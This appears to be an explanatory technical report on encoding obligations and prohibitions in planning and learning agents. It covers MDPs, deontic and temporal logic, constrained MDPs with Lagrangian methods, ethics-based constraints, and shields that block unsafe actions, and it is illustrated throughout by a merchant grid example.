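# Encoding obligations and prohibitions in agents that plan and learn

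## Planning agents, norms, and the example used throughout

An artificial agent that plans over many steps normally picks the course of action with the highest expected reward. Normative planning is the study of how to make such an agent also respect obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The agent may be a delivery robot, a car or a character in a computer game, and the rules may come from law, morality or good manners. These rules usually require more than safety. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that avoids every collision but drives so oddly or rudely that the people around it react in unsafe ways.

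Research on agents that plan and learn under norms draws on two older lines of work. Decision theory and machine learning provide methods for choosing well when outcomes are uncertain. Deontic logic, the logic of duty, provides an account of what follows from the claim that something is obligatory or permitted. Georg Henrik von Wright introduced its modern form in 1951. The two are hard to combine because planners work with numbers, while deontic logic works with sentences. Many researchers therefore connect them through temporal logic, a notation for describing what happens over time that computer scientists also use to reason about programs.

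### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a planning agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A(s) of actions available in each state s, a transition function Pr(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in s, and a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in s. For example, a merchant's cart that goes east from a muddy field might reach the next field with probability 0.8 and get stuck with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so how the cart reached the muddy field doesn't affect them.

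A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses a more general kind, which gives every action a probability in each state, so the agent may choose at random. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) distinguishes stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, from more general policies that depend on the whole history of states and actions.

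To compare policies one adds up the rewards. The discounted return from time t is

G(t) = R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + …

where R(t) is the reward at time t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible. A γ below 1 keeps an endless sum finite and favours early rewards over late ones, sometimes enough to change the decision. With γ = 0.9, a sale worth 10 that lies ten steps away has a present value of about 3.5, and a sale worth 6 that lies four steps away has a present value of about 3.9. For a journey that is certain to end, γ = 1 does no harm.

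An agent that has the transition probabilities can calculate an optimal policy. An agent that lacks them can learn one by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning. The best-known method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to be expected from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

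The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. Once the estimates have converged, the agent takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

The model described so far cannot mark a place as dangerous or a delivery as late, so it needs labels. A labelled MDP adds a function L that attaches to each state the set of basic facts true there, for instance {at danger} for bandit country, or {at market, sundown} for the market after dark. Some versions, including the one in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, label pairs of state and action, so that a rule can also mention what the agent does. A rule about dangerous areas is useless to an agent that cannot tell when it is in one. In their work on deep learning, Neufeld and colleagues concede that a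 ready-made labelling would be a strong assumption in many real settings, and they suggest that a separate technique such as object detection could supply it.

### What a norm is

O(p) means "p is obligatory", F(p) means "p is forbidden" and P(p) means "p is permitted". The traditional scheme, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), takes obligation as basic and defines the other two from it. To forbid p is to make its absence obligatory, so F(p) is O(¬p), with ¬ for "not". To permit p is to have no obligation against it, so P(p) is ¬O(¬p). If two obligations never contradict each other, everything is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. That condition is open to doubt, since a person can promise the same evening to two people.

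Most norms hold only under a condition. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q is the case, and an unconditional norm is one whose condition is always true. Conditions also allow a second, stronger sense of permission, in which a permission is an exception to a prohibition that otherwise stands, rather than just the absence of a prohibition. For example, dangerous areas may be forbidden to merchants, but a merchant with an armed escort is permitted to enter them. Most of the work on norms in reinforcement learning uses permission in this stronger sense. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls a norm "defeated" when the condition of such an exception holds.

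Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms, which regulate behaviour. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the manager. An agent can apply the prohibition on theft to raw observations only after a rule of this kind classifies "left with an unpaid item" as "stole".

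A norm differs from the physical limits and goals that also steer a planner. A wall on the map is a physical limit. In the cell below it, the action "go north" is absent from A(s) or has no chance of success, so no plan has to provide for the merchant walking through the wall. A goal enters through the reward, and a merchant who sells less ore than it could have has done worse but has done nothing wrong. The prohibition on dangerous areas is a norm because the merchant can enter them, and may well profit by it, but breaks a rule by doing so.

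Logicians distinguish obligations from physical limits by noting that p can be obligatory and still be false, because people break their obligations, whereas p must be true if it is necessary. A model in which violations cannot occur therefore omits an essential feature of norms, along with anything that depends on a violation, such as a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force only when the agent has broken another norm.

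Unlike a wall, a norm can also stop applying without anyone violating it. A stronger norm or an exception may override it, or an authority may lift it for a week. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent suspend a norm for a single time step, with a penalty proportional to the norm's importance.

The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation in terms of violation, so that "p is obligatory" means that if p fails, then necessarily someone is liable to a sanction. Stig Kanger proposed a similar definition at about the same time, in which p is obligatory if p must hold whenever all normative demands are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kanger's definition looks circular, since the notion of a normative demand seems to contain the notion of obligation already. Anderson's appears to avoid this circularity, unless "liable" just means that punishment is permissible,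 though the encyclopedia leaves open whether his definition is plausible. Whatever its merits as a definition, Anderson's proposal is convenient for engineers because a program can check for the conditions of a violation and assign a number to each violation.

### Temporal formulas and the memory they need

Violations take place in time. "The merchant reached the market before sunset" is a fact about a whole afternoon and cannot be read off any one moment of it. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes such facts. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, that is, a sequence of moments, each with its set of labels. To the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" it adds four operators:

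| Operator | Name | True at a moment when |
|---|---|---|
| ○p | next | p holds at the next moment |
| ◇p | eventually | p holds now or at some later moment |
| □p | always | p holds now and at every later moment |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that |

Many authors write X, F and G for next, eventually and always, but this report uses the symbols above so that F can stand for "forbidden". Only "next" and "until" are needed, since ◇p is the same as "true U p" and □p is the same as ¬◇¬p. LTL in its original form describes infinite traces, while the variant LTLf describes finite ones, which suits a journey that ends.

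In this notation, □¬at danger is true of a trip exactly when the merchant never enters a dangerous area, and ◇at danger is true exactly when it does. The formula (¬at market) U sundown is true of an afternoon when the sun sets before any visit to the market. These formulas contain no "ought". They only describe trips that keep or break a norm, so something else must make the difference matter to the agent.

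A planner cannot use such a formula directly, because rewards in an MDP depend on the present state and action, whereas the formula depends on the whole trace. The remedy is to translate the formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that takes in the trace one moment at a time and keeps only as much of the past as the formula requires. The automaton for "never enter a dangerous area" has two states. It starts in the one named "clear" and moves as follows:

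| Current state | Next state if the labels lack "at danger" | Next state if the labels include "at danger" |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | entered |
| entered | entered | entered |

If the automaton is in "clear" when the trip ends, □¬at danger is true of the trip. If it is in "entered", the violation formula ◇at danger is true. The same automaton can check either formula, depending on which state is marked as accepting. Infinite traces have no final moment, so Kasenberg and Scheutz need a more complex kind of automaton, the Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects a trace according to which states recur forever.

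The last step is to run the automaton alongside the MDP. Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is a place on the map and q is a state of the automaton. The available actions are those of s. The probability that action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is the original Pr(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the labels of s′, and zero otherwise. The probabilities of moving between places are therefore unchanged, and q keeps the automaton's record of the path so far.

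Two trips can end at the market, one through bandit country and one around it. In the original MDP both end in the same state, so no stationary policy can act differently after them. In the product, the first ends in (market, entered) and the second in (market, clear). If the town charges a fee at the gate to any merchant who has crossed a dangerous area, that fee is not a legitimate reward in the original MDP, because it depends on the past. It is legitimate in the product, where it depends only on the current pair. A policy that is optimal in the product is also optimal for the original problem with its history-dependent rewards, and ordinary methods such as Q-learning can find it.

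The prohibition alone does not require all of this, because the agent can count visits to dangerous areas by checking the label of its current cell. It needs memory for the deadline, because at sunset the merchant may be on an empty road, and whether it has violated its obligation depends on whether it visited the market earlier in the day.

The automaton in the table never leaves the state "entered", so it doesn't count a second visit to a dangerous area. In the restraining-bolt paper, Neufeld and colleagues avoid this problem by returning the automaton for such a prohibition to its starting state after each violation, so that each new violation is counted.

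This memory enlarges the state space, because each norm adds an automaton and the numbers of states multiply. A map with 100 states, a two-state automaton for the danger norm and a three-state automaton for the deadline (no duty pending, duty pending, deadline missed) make a product of up to 600 states, although the agent may be unable to reach some of them.

### The merchant's four routes

This report uses one small example to compare ways of building norms into a planner. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, introduced a grid game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them across a map to sell. The version here is much simpler, and its numbers are invented.

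The merchant starts at home in the morning under two norms. It is obliged to reach the market before sunset and forbidden to enter dangerous areas. It can take the long road around the bandits, the short road through one dangerous area, or the ore road, which passes a rich deposit and crosses two dangerous areas. It can also stay at home. Each dangerous area takes one step to cross, so each entry counts as one violation of the prohibition. Revenue is the expected total for the whole trip, without discounting, and the market pays the same prices after dark, so arriving late does not reduce revenue.

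| Route | Revenue | Dangerous entries | Probability of missing the deadline | Probability of keeping both norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long road | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short road | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ore road | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Staying home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A merchant that maximises reward takes the ore road because 10 is the highest figure in the revenue column, and the other columns do not affect its choice. It will break the prohibition twice on every trip and miss the deadline on one trip in ten. The plan is correct for the problem the merchant solved, which did not include the norms.

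Removing every route that can break a norm would leave the merchant with no options. The short road and the ore road are certain to break the prohibition, and staying at home is certain to miss the deadline. Only the long road offers any chance of keeping both norms, and that chance is one half. Mixing routes does not improve it. A merchant that tosses a fair coin between the long road and the short road averages earnings of 5 and 0.5 dangerous entries per trip, with a 0.25 probability of being late, but its chance of keeping both norms on a given trip falls to one quarter. The designer has to decide how much each norm matters relative to the other and to revenue, and how much risk of violation to accept.

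Researchers have proposed five main ways to build the two norms into the merchant's planning. The first treats a norm as a limit on expected cost, so the merchant earns as much as it can while keeping its average number of dangerous entries and its probability of lateness under fixed ceilings. The second checks each action with a component called a shield, which blocks any action that could lead to a violation. The third writes each norm as a temporal formula and penalises the agent for breaking it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) take this approach in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalising violations rather than rewarding compliance. The fourth, used by those who think norms need a reasoner that can handle exceptions, attaches an external module that rules out actions, adds punishments for violations, or does both. Neufeld and van Berkel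 (2026) call this module a normative supervisor in *Normative Narrator*. The fifth, from logicians of agency, ranks the outcomes of the merchant's possible choices and holds that it ought to do whatever its best choices have in common.

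## The view that a norm is a limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) leaves the merchant's reward exactly as it was and gives each norm a cost function and a budget of its own. The cost function C_i(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, typically 1 if the step violates norm i and 0 if it doesn't. The budget d_i is the largest expected total of that cost that the designer will accept. The agent then has to

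maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C_i(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d_i for every norm i

where the sums run over the time steps t, and E is the average over everything that may happen under the chosen policy. Authors differ on where the agent starts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, average over the possible starting states, while Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, require the budget to hold from every state.

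For the merchant, the first cost is 1 on each step into a dangerous area. The second is 1 on the step when the sun sets if the merchant has not yet been to market, so the state has to include the deadline automaton. With γ = 1, the expected totals are the expected number of dangerous entries and the probability of missing the deadline. Suppose the designer limits these to 0.5 entries per trip and a probability of 0.25.

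### The linear program

When the transition probabilities are known, the usual method is to solve for something other than the policy. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to take action a in state s. These numbers are the policy's occupancy measures, and both reward and cost are weighted sums of them. The problem becomes

maximise Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s′, a′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ Pr(s, a, s′) μ(s, a) for every state s′

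μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

Σ μ(s, a) C_i(s, a) ≤ d_i for every norm i

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the sum on the left of the second line runs over the actions a′ available there. That line ensures that the agent acts in s′ only as often as it starts or arrives there. The norm adds one inequality, the last line, to a standard program for an ordinary MDP. The solution defines a policy that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ(s, a′) over all actions a′ in s.

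The program is linear, so solvers can handle large instances. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) proves that, under some technical conditions, the program has the same best value as the original problem and a randomised stationary policy achieves it.

The merchant makes only one decision, so its occupancy measures are the probabilities of its four options: the long road (l), the short road (s), the ore road (o) and staying home (h). The danger budget requires s + 2o ≤ 0.5. The lateness budget requires 0.5l + 0.1o + h ≤ 0.25, which is the same as s + 0.8o − h ≥ 0.5 because the four probabilities add up to 1. Both can hold only if o and h are zero and s is exactly 0.5. The only feasible policy is therefore the fair coin toss between the long road and the short road, which earns 5 on average, so revenue has no influence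 on the choice.

### Multipliers as prices

A second method turns the limits into prices. Write J_R for a policy's expected return and J_i for its expected cost under norm i. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_i (J_i(π) − d_i)

with a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each norm. For fixed multipliers this is an ordinary MDP, in which the agent pays λ_i for each unit of cost i and gets a refund of λ_i d_i for its allowance. One looks for the multipliers at which the agent's best achievable total is lowest. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that under suitable conditions this lowest total is equal to the best value of the constrained problem.

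If the merchant pays 4 for each dangerous entry and 4 for a missed deadline, the long road is worth 4 − 2 = 2, the short road 6 − 4 = 2, the ore road 10 − 8 − 0.4 = 1.6, and staying home −4. The refund for the two allowances is 2 + 1 = 3. Adding it to the best value, 2, gives 5, which is the revenue of the coin toss.

These penalties make the ore road unattractive, but they leave the merchant indifferent between the short and long roads instead of making it toss a coin. Taking the short road every day scores just as well, although it uses twice the danger budget. If the penalty for a dangerous entry goes up slightly, the merchant always takes the long road and is late half the time. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result that no reward function that stays fixed over time can express a class of problems that includes constrained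 MDPs.

### Choosing by lot which norm to break

Other problems can also require a coin toss. A problem with L limits may need a policy that randomises in up to L states, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a treatment of learning algorithms for MDPs. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the unique best policy is generally random and depends on the probability of starting in each state. By contrast, an ordinary MDP always has a non-random policy that is best from every state.

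For the merchant, randomising means deciding by lot which norm to put at risk, the deadline on the long road or the prohibition on the short one. Two mornings may be alike in every respect that the merchant can observe, and on one of them it breaks the prohibition and on the other it doesn't. Someone who asks why it went through bandit country today will find no reason that has to do with today. The justification belongs to the lottery, whose averages are within both budgets, and no actual trip contains half a dangerous entry. (Whether an average is the right standard for a norm is a separate dispute.)

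People accept lotteries when a burden has to fall somewhere and nothing else decides where. The merchant's situation is a little like that, since taking either road every day would exceed one of the limits. Random choice is harder to accept in a machine whose movements other people have to predict, such as the self-driving car that changes lanes at random in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024). But finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases, though the same paper shows how to get close to the best one in reasonable time. If the merchant must settle on one road, it has no admissible plan until the designer raises one of the limits.

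The difficulty is smaller when states and actions vary continuously, because deterministic policies are then good enough, a result that *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on. Intuitively, fine differences between states can replace the coin. For example, a merchant with a thermometer could take the short road on the warmer half of mornings. Engineers can also train a randomised policy and switch off the randomness before deployment. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that this leads to the best deterministic policy under certain assumptions about the noise.

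### A moral principle as a constraint

Most work on CMDPs is about safety or resources. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) use the same program for ethics. Their "ethically compliant autonomous system" has three parts. The decision-making model is an MDP that describes the task without any ethics. The ethical context holds the information needed for ethical judgments, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle is a function that classifies each policy as moral or immoral, and the system looks for the most valuable moral policy.

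To make the principle usable by a solver, they rewrite it as a condition on occupancy measures and add it to the linear program, which stays linear if the condition is linear. They do this for three ethical theories, in versions they describe as simplified.

Divine command theory holds that an act is wrong if a divine authority forbids it. The ethical context is a set of forbidden states, and the constraint is

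Pr(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0 for every state s, action a and forbidden state f

so the agent may never take an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. In CMDP terms this is a budget of zero, which leaves nothing to average over. If the dangerous areas are the forbidden states, the merchant takes the long road and earns 4. If being late is forbidden as well, no policy is left, and the system is "unrealizable" in the terminology of Svegliato and colleagues. They advise the developer to reconsider the design in such a case.

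The theory of prima facie duties, which comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, recognises several basic duties that can pull against each other. Here the ethical context lists the duties, a penalty for neglecting each one in each state, and a tolerance τ. With φ(s′) for the sum of the penalties for all duties neglected in s′, the constraint is

Σ μ(s, a) Σ Pr(s, a, s′) φ(s′) ≤ τ

This is an ordinary CMDP budget, except that all the duties share it, so the sizes of the penalties determine which duty the agent violates. If the merchant's two violations carry a penalty of 1 each and the tolerance is 0.75, the best policy is again to choose between the long and the short road by coin toss.

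In virtue ethics the right act is what a person of good character would do. The ethical context is a set of recorded trajectories by moral exemplars, and μ(s, a) must be zero unless some exemplar took action a in state s. A merchant whose exemplars always went the long way round will do the same. It has no permitted action at all in a place where no exemplar has been. (For approved actions the published constraint sets a ceiling of 1, which, read literally, also restricts how often the agent may repeat them. That can hardly be the intention.)

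Svegliato and colleagues tested the three encodings on a simulated self-driving car that crosses a city by streets, county roads and highways. The car can drive at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour below it or 10 above it, and each road has heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2. Reward depends only on time. Driving above the limit counts as "hazardous", and driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic counts as "inconsiderate". They measured the "price of morality", the largest loss of value, across all states, from following the best moral policy instead of the best policy overall. The table gives this loss for three journeys as a percentage of the value of the best policy overall.

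| Encoding | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | hazardous states forbidden | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | inconsiderate states forbidden too | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
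| Virtue ethics | cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The cautious exemplars slow the car exactly as much as the longer list of forbidden states does, presumably because the fastest permitted way to drive is the same under both. Under prima facie duties with a tolerance of 9, the car uses up its allowance as the merchant does, by choosing at random, with fixed probabilities, whether to speed on the first road.

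In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics, none experienced in ethics, each had to make the car obey two requirements. It should never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, and the expected number of times it sped in light traffic or drove at the limit in heavy traffic should be at most one. Each expert did this once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance. With the duties, every policy was optimal for the journey and had exactly one expected violation. With the reward function, most policies failed, because they were either faster with more than one violation or slower with fewer. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the duties and 45 with the reward function.

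The study had only seven participants, and the test suited the constraint, because "at most once in expectation" is already a budget that the experts only had to type in. In the reward version they had to search for a suitable penalty, and as the merchant's case shows, every penalty may produce either too many violations or too few, so scatter on both sides of the target is to be expected. The study is good evidence that a budget is the easier way to state a requirement of this form, but it doesn't test whether moral requirements usually have this form.

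In an earlier demonstration, described in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), the same group sent a robot through a library with duties to be quiet and keep its distance from people. These duties reduced its performance by 15.2%. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein later added constraints based on act utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and John Rawls's veil of ignorance in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*. These theories require a model of everyone whose interests count. The veil of ignorance requires the agent's expected value in a situation to be within a tolerance of what each other person would have in the same situation, disregarding who is who. Nashed and colleagues warn that the work needed to generate such constraints can grow exponentially with the number of people.

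### How well learning agents keep to their budgets

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and a variable for every pair of state and action, which rules it out for a walking robot with continuous joint angles. Such an agent has to learn its policy, and it adjusts the multiplier as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

Here J_C is the cost measured in recent episodes and α is a step size. The multiplier rises while this cost is above the limit and falls while it is below it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning for agents that learn without a model of their surroundings. A common one is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural networks to choose actions.

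The merchant example shows why this causes trouble during training. If we drop the deadline and keep only the danger budget of 0.5, the ore road is best at any price below 3 per entry, and the long road is best above 3. If the price starts at zero with α = 0.2, and the merchant always switches at once to the best road, it takes the ore road for about ten updates, at four times its budget, while the price rises by 0.3 per update. It then switches to the long road, the price falls by 0.1 per update, and the merchant soon returns to the ore road. In the long run it takes the ore road in a quarter of the updates, so its average danger over training is exactly 0.5, but it never has a policy that uses the budget as intended.

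Neural networks change more gradually than this, but they show the same swings. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attributed these swings to the multiplier only adding up past violations, and they made it also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a cycle in which the penalty is first too weak and then far too strong, so the agent alternates between violations and excessive caution. On a simulated task where a car pushes an object, Zhang and colleagues measured violations in 68% of training with PPO-Lagrangian, 62% with the 2020 correction and 42% with their own method, which also estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost.

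Constrained policy optimisation instead solves a small local problem at each update, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. It improves the reward as much as possible while keeping the new policy's estimated cost within budget and limiting how far the policy may move. The estimate can be wrong, and the method is more complicated to program than PPO-Lagrangian.

The broadest recent comparison is the CRAX benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, which has eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method for 500 million steps, usually repeating this ten times, and counted it as safe on a task if its average cost per episode ended below 25. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each method was safe.

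| Method | Treatment of the limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores cost | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| PPOCost | subtracts cost from reward | 88 | 38 | 25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | learns a multiplier | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO-PID | learns a multiplier with the 2020 correction | 100 | 50 | 88 |
| FOCOPS | bounds expected cost and keeps updates small | 75 | 88 | 88 |
| P3O | raises a penalty when over budget | 62 | 75 | 75 |
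| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 75 | 62 | 38 |
| PPOSauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 38 | 25 | 12 |

PPO-Lagrangian kept to its budget most reliably but seldom earned a high reward. It had the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24 combinations of task and level, against eight for P3O and six for FOCOPS. But P3O generally exceeded its budget by the most during training. On one task, in which a humanoid has to respect a speed limit, its average excess over the whole of training was larger than the budget itself. All the methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues tracked on that task ended within budget, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it earlier in training.

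Results elsewhere are worse. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested methods on a simulated driving task called FormulaOne, also with a budget of 25. FOCOPS, P3O and a third method stayed within the budget at the easiest level. At the next level every run exceeded it, with average costs between 45 and 133, and no method finished a single stage of the route. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) used PPO-Lagrangian to limit how many clarifying questions a coding language model asks. With budgets of 0.5 and 0.75 questions per task, the multiplier settled at a positive value. Training did not meet a budget of zero within 80 rounds, and the one model trained with a budget of 0.25 exceeded it when tested.

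An average cost within budget can also hide frequent violations. In final tests on a simulated swimmer, Zhang and colleagues report a violation rate of 28% for PPO with the 2020 correction and 14% for their own method. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a running task where the method with the lower average cost exceeded its budget more often. A learner can also get worse after reaching its best performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a Lagrangian learner with a budget of 1% violations on a simulated pendulum. Its best saved version had about 8%, and its final versions averaged 43%, with very large differences between runs. A competing method that overrode the learner's choice whenever a violation was predicted had no violations.

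### The case for keeping the limit separate

Defenders of this approach can accept that learning algorithms often miss their budgets and still hold that a budget is the right target, mainly because it states a norm in terms that an outsider can check. A town council can understand "at most one late delivery in four," and anyone with a record of the merchant's trips can test it without knowing what the merchant earns. This kind of check revealed the overshoots described in the previous paragraphs.

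The effect of a penalty inside the reward, unlike that of a budget, depends on the size of the other rewards. If the market doubles its prices while the penalties stay at 4 for each dangerous entry and 4 for each missed deadline, the long road is worth 6 after penalties, the short road 8 and the ore road 11.6. The merchant therefore goes back to crossing two dangerous areas a day, although the norms have not changed. Under the two budgets it would keep tossing its coin. The CRAX results give this some support, since subtracting cost from reward was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian on the easiest tasks and far less safe on the hardest.

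Some researchers want agents to trade norms off against task performance. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, add the sanctions for breaking norms to a robot's task reward and let the robot break a norm if the total favours doing so. Svegliato and colleagues object that such a sum puts ethics and task performance on a single scale without anyone having decided how much each should count, and that small changes to these weights can have large and unforeseen effects on behaviour. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues on more practical grounds that the problems people want solved are more often than not easiest to state with several objectives.

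A method that can show when no policy meets the limits also has an advantage. An agent with penalties always finds some policy, however bad, because penalties lower a policy's score without ruling it out. If the merchant's danger budget were 0.4 instead of 0.5, its linear program would have no solution, and its owner would know before the merchant left home that it couldn't keep both limits.

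## The view that a norm is a check on each action

A merchant can keep its average number of entries into dangerous areas within budget and still enter bandit country on a particular day. An agent may also exceed the budget many times while learning to keep it. Shielding addresses both problems by checking each action before it takes effect. The shield is separate from the agent and can either block an action or replace it.

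Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. They argue mainly that the guarantee does not depend on the agent's training. A shield needs to observe only what the agent proposes and what happens next, so the same shield works for a table of Q-values or a deep neural network, and it works from the first step of training, when the agent is still acting largely at random. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, add that building a shield usually takes less computation than verifying the whole system, because it requires only a small model of the safety-relevant aspects.

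### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a water tank that holds 100 litres. While its valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, which for opening gives the formula

□((closed ∧ ○open) → (○○open ∧ ○○○open))

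The agent has to learn to run the tank on as little energy as possible, and the shield has to enforce the rules while the agent learns.

A program translates the rules into a safety automaton, which works like the automaton for "never enter a dangerous area". Some of its states are safe, and a trace obeys the rules as long as the automaton stays in them. The designer then supplies an abstraction, a second automaton that describes roughly what the environment can do. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can treat many real situations as one, but it must include everything that can happen.

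The two automata together define a game between the agent and the environment. In each round the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton ever leaves its safe states while the environment is still behaving as the abstraction allows. To find the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, the program starts with all the safe states of the game and repeatedly deletes those in which the agent could run out of good answers:

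W(0) = all safe states

W(k+1) = the states g in W(k) in which, for every observation l, some action a has next(g, l, a) in W(k)

where next(g, l, a) is the state that follows. When there is nothing more to delete, the remaining states are the winning region W. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows exactly those actions a for which next(g, l, a) is in W.

For the tank, the program deletes the state "98 litres, valve open for one more second", because the level could reach 100. It then deletes 96 litres with two seconds to go, and 94 litres with three. The finished shield therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. The program deletes a state whenever it could lead to an overflow, however unlikely.

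Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction would make it risky whatever the agent did afterwards. A coarse abstraction rules out fewer bad outcomes, so the shield blocks more actions, but the agent is no less safe.

### Offering actions and correcting them

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. This kind of shield also works for an agent that has finished learning and cannot read a list. The agent may submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield then executes the first safe one.

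If a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the designer can either punish the agent for the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward that the substitute earned. Crediting the action gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and punishment does not guarantee that it will stop. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that either way the shield has to stay on after training.

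The safety guarantee requires that the environment be an MDP, that the abstraction cover all its behaviour, and that the agent start inside the winning region. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won for the agent, because no plan could have allowed for it. In the tank's game, the shield then no longer blocks any action.

A shield and the original MDP together form a product MDP, so any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges under a shield. The agent must observe the shield's state as well as its own, unless the rules are simple and need no memory. A post-posed shield must also choose substitute actions with fixed probabilities, or the product MDP would change during learning.

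### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four tasks. Two were grid worlds in which a robot trained by Q-learning had to visit coloured regions without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. In the smaller grid, it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Building the shield took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger. Only unshielded robots had negative rewards, and shielded robots tended to learn faster. In the smaller grid, a shielded robot reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded robot with a large penalty for violations never did. In the larger grid, the only robot to find the best route submitted three ranked choices to its shield and was not penalised when the shield corrected it.

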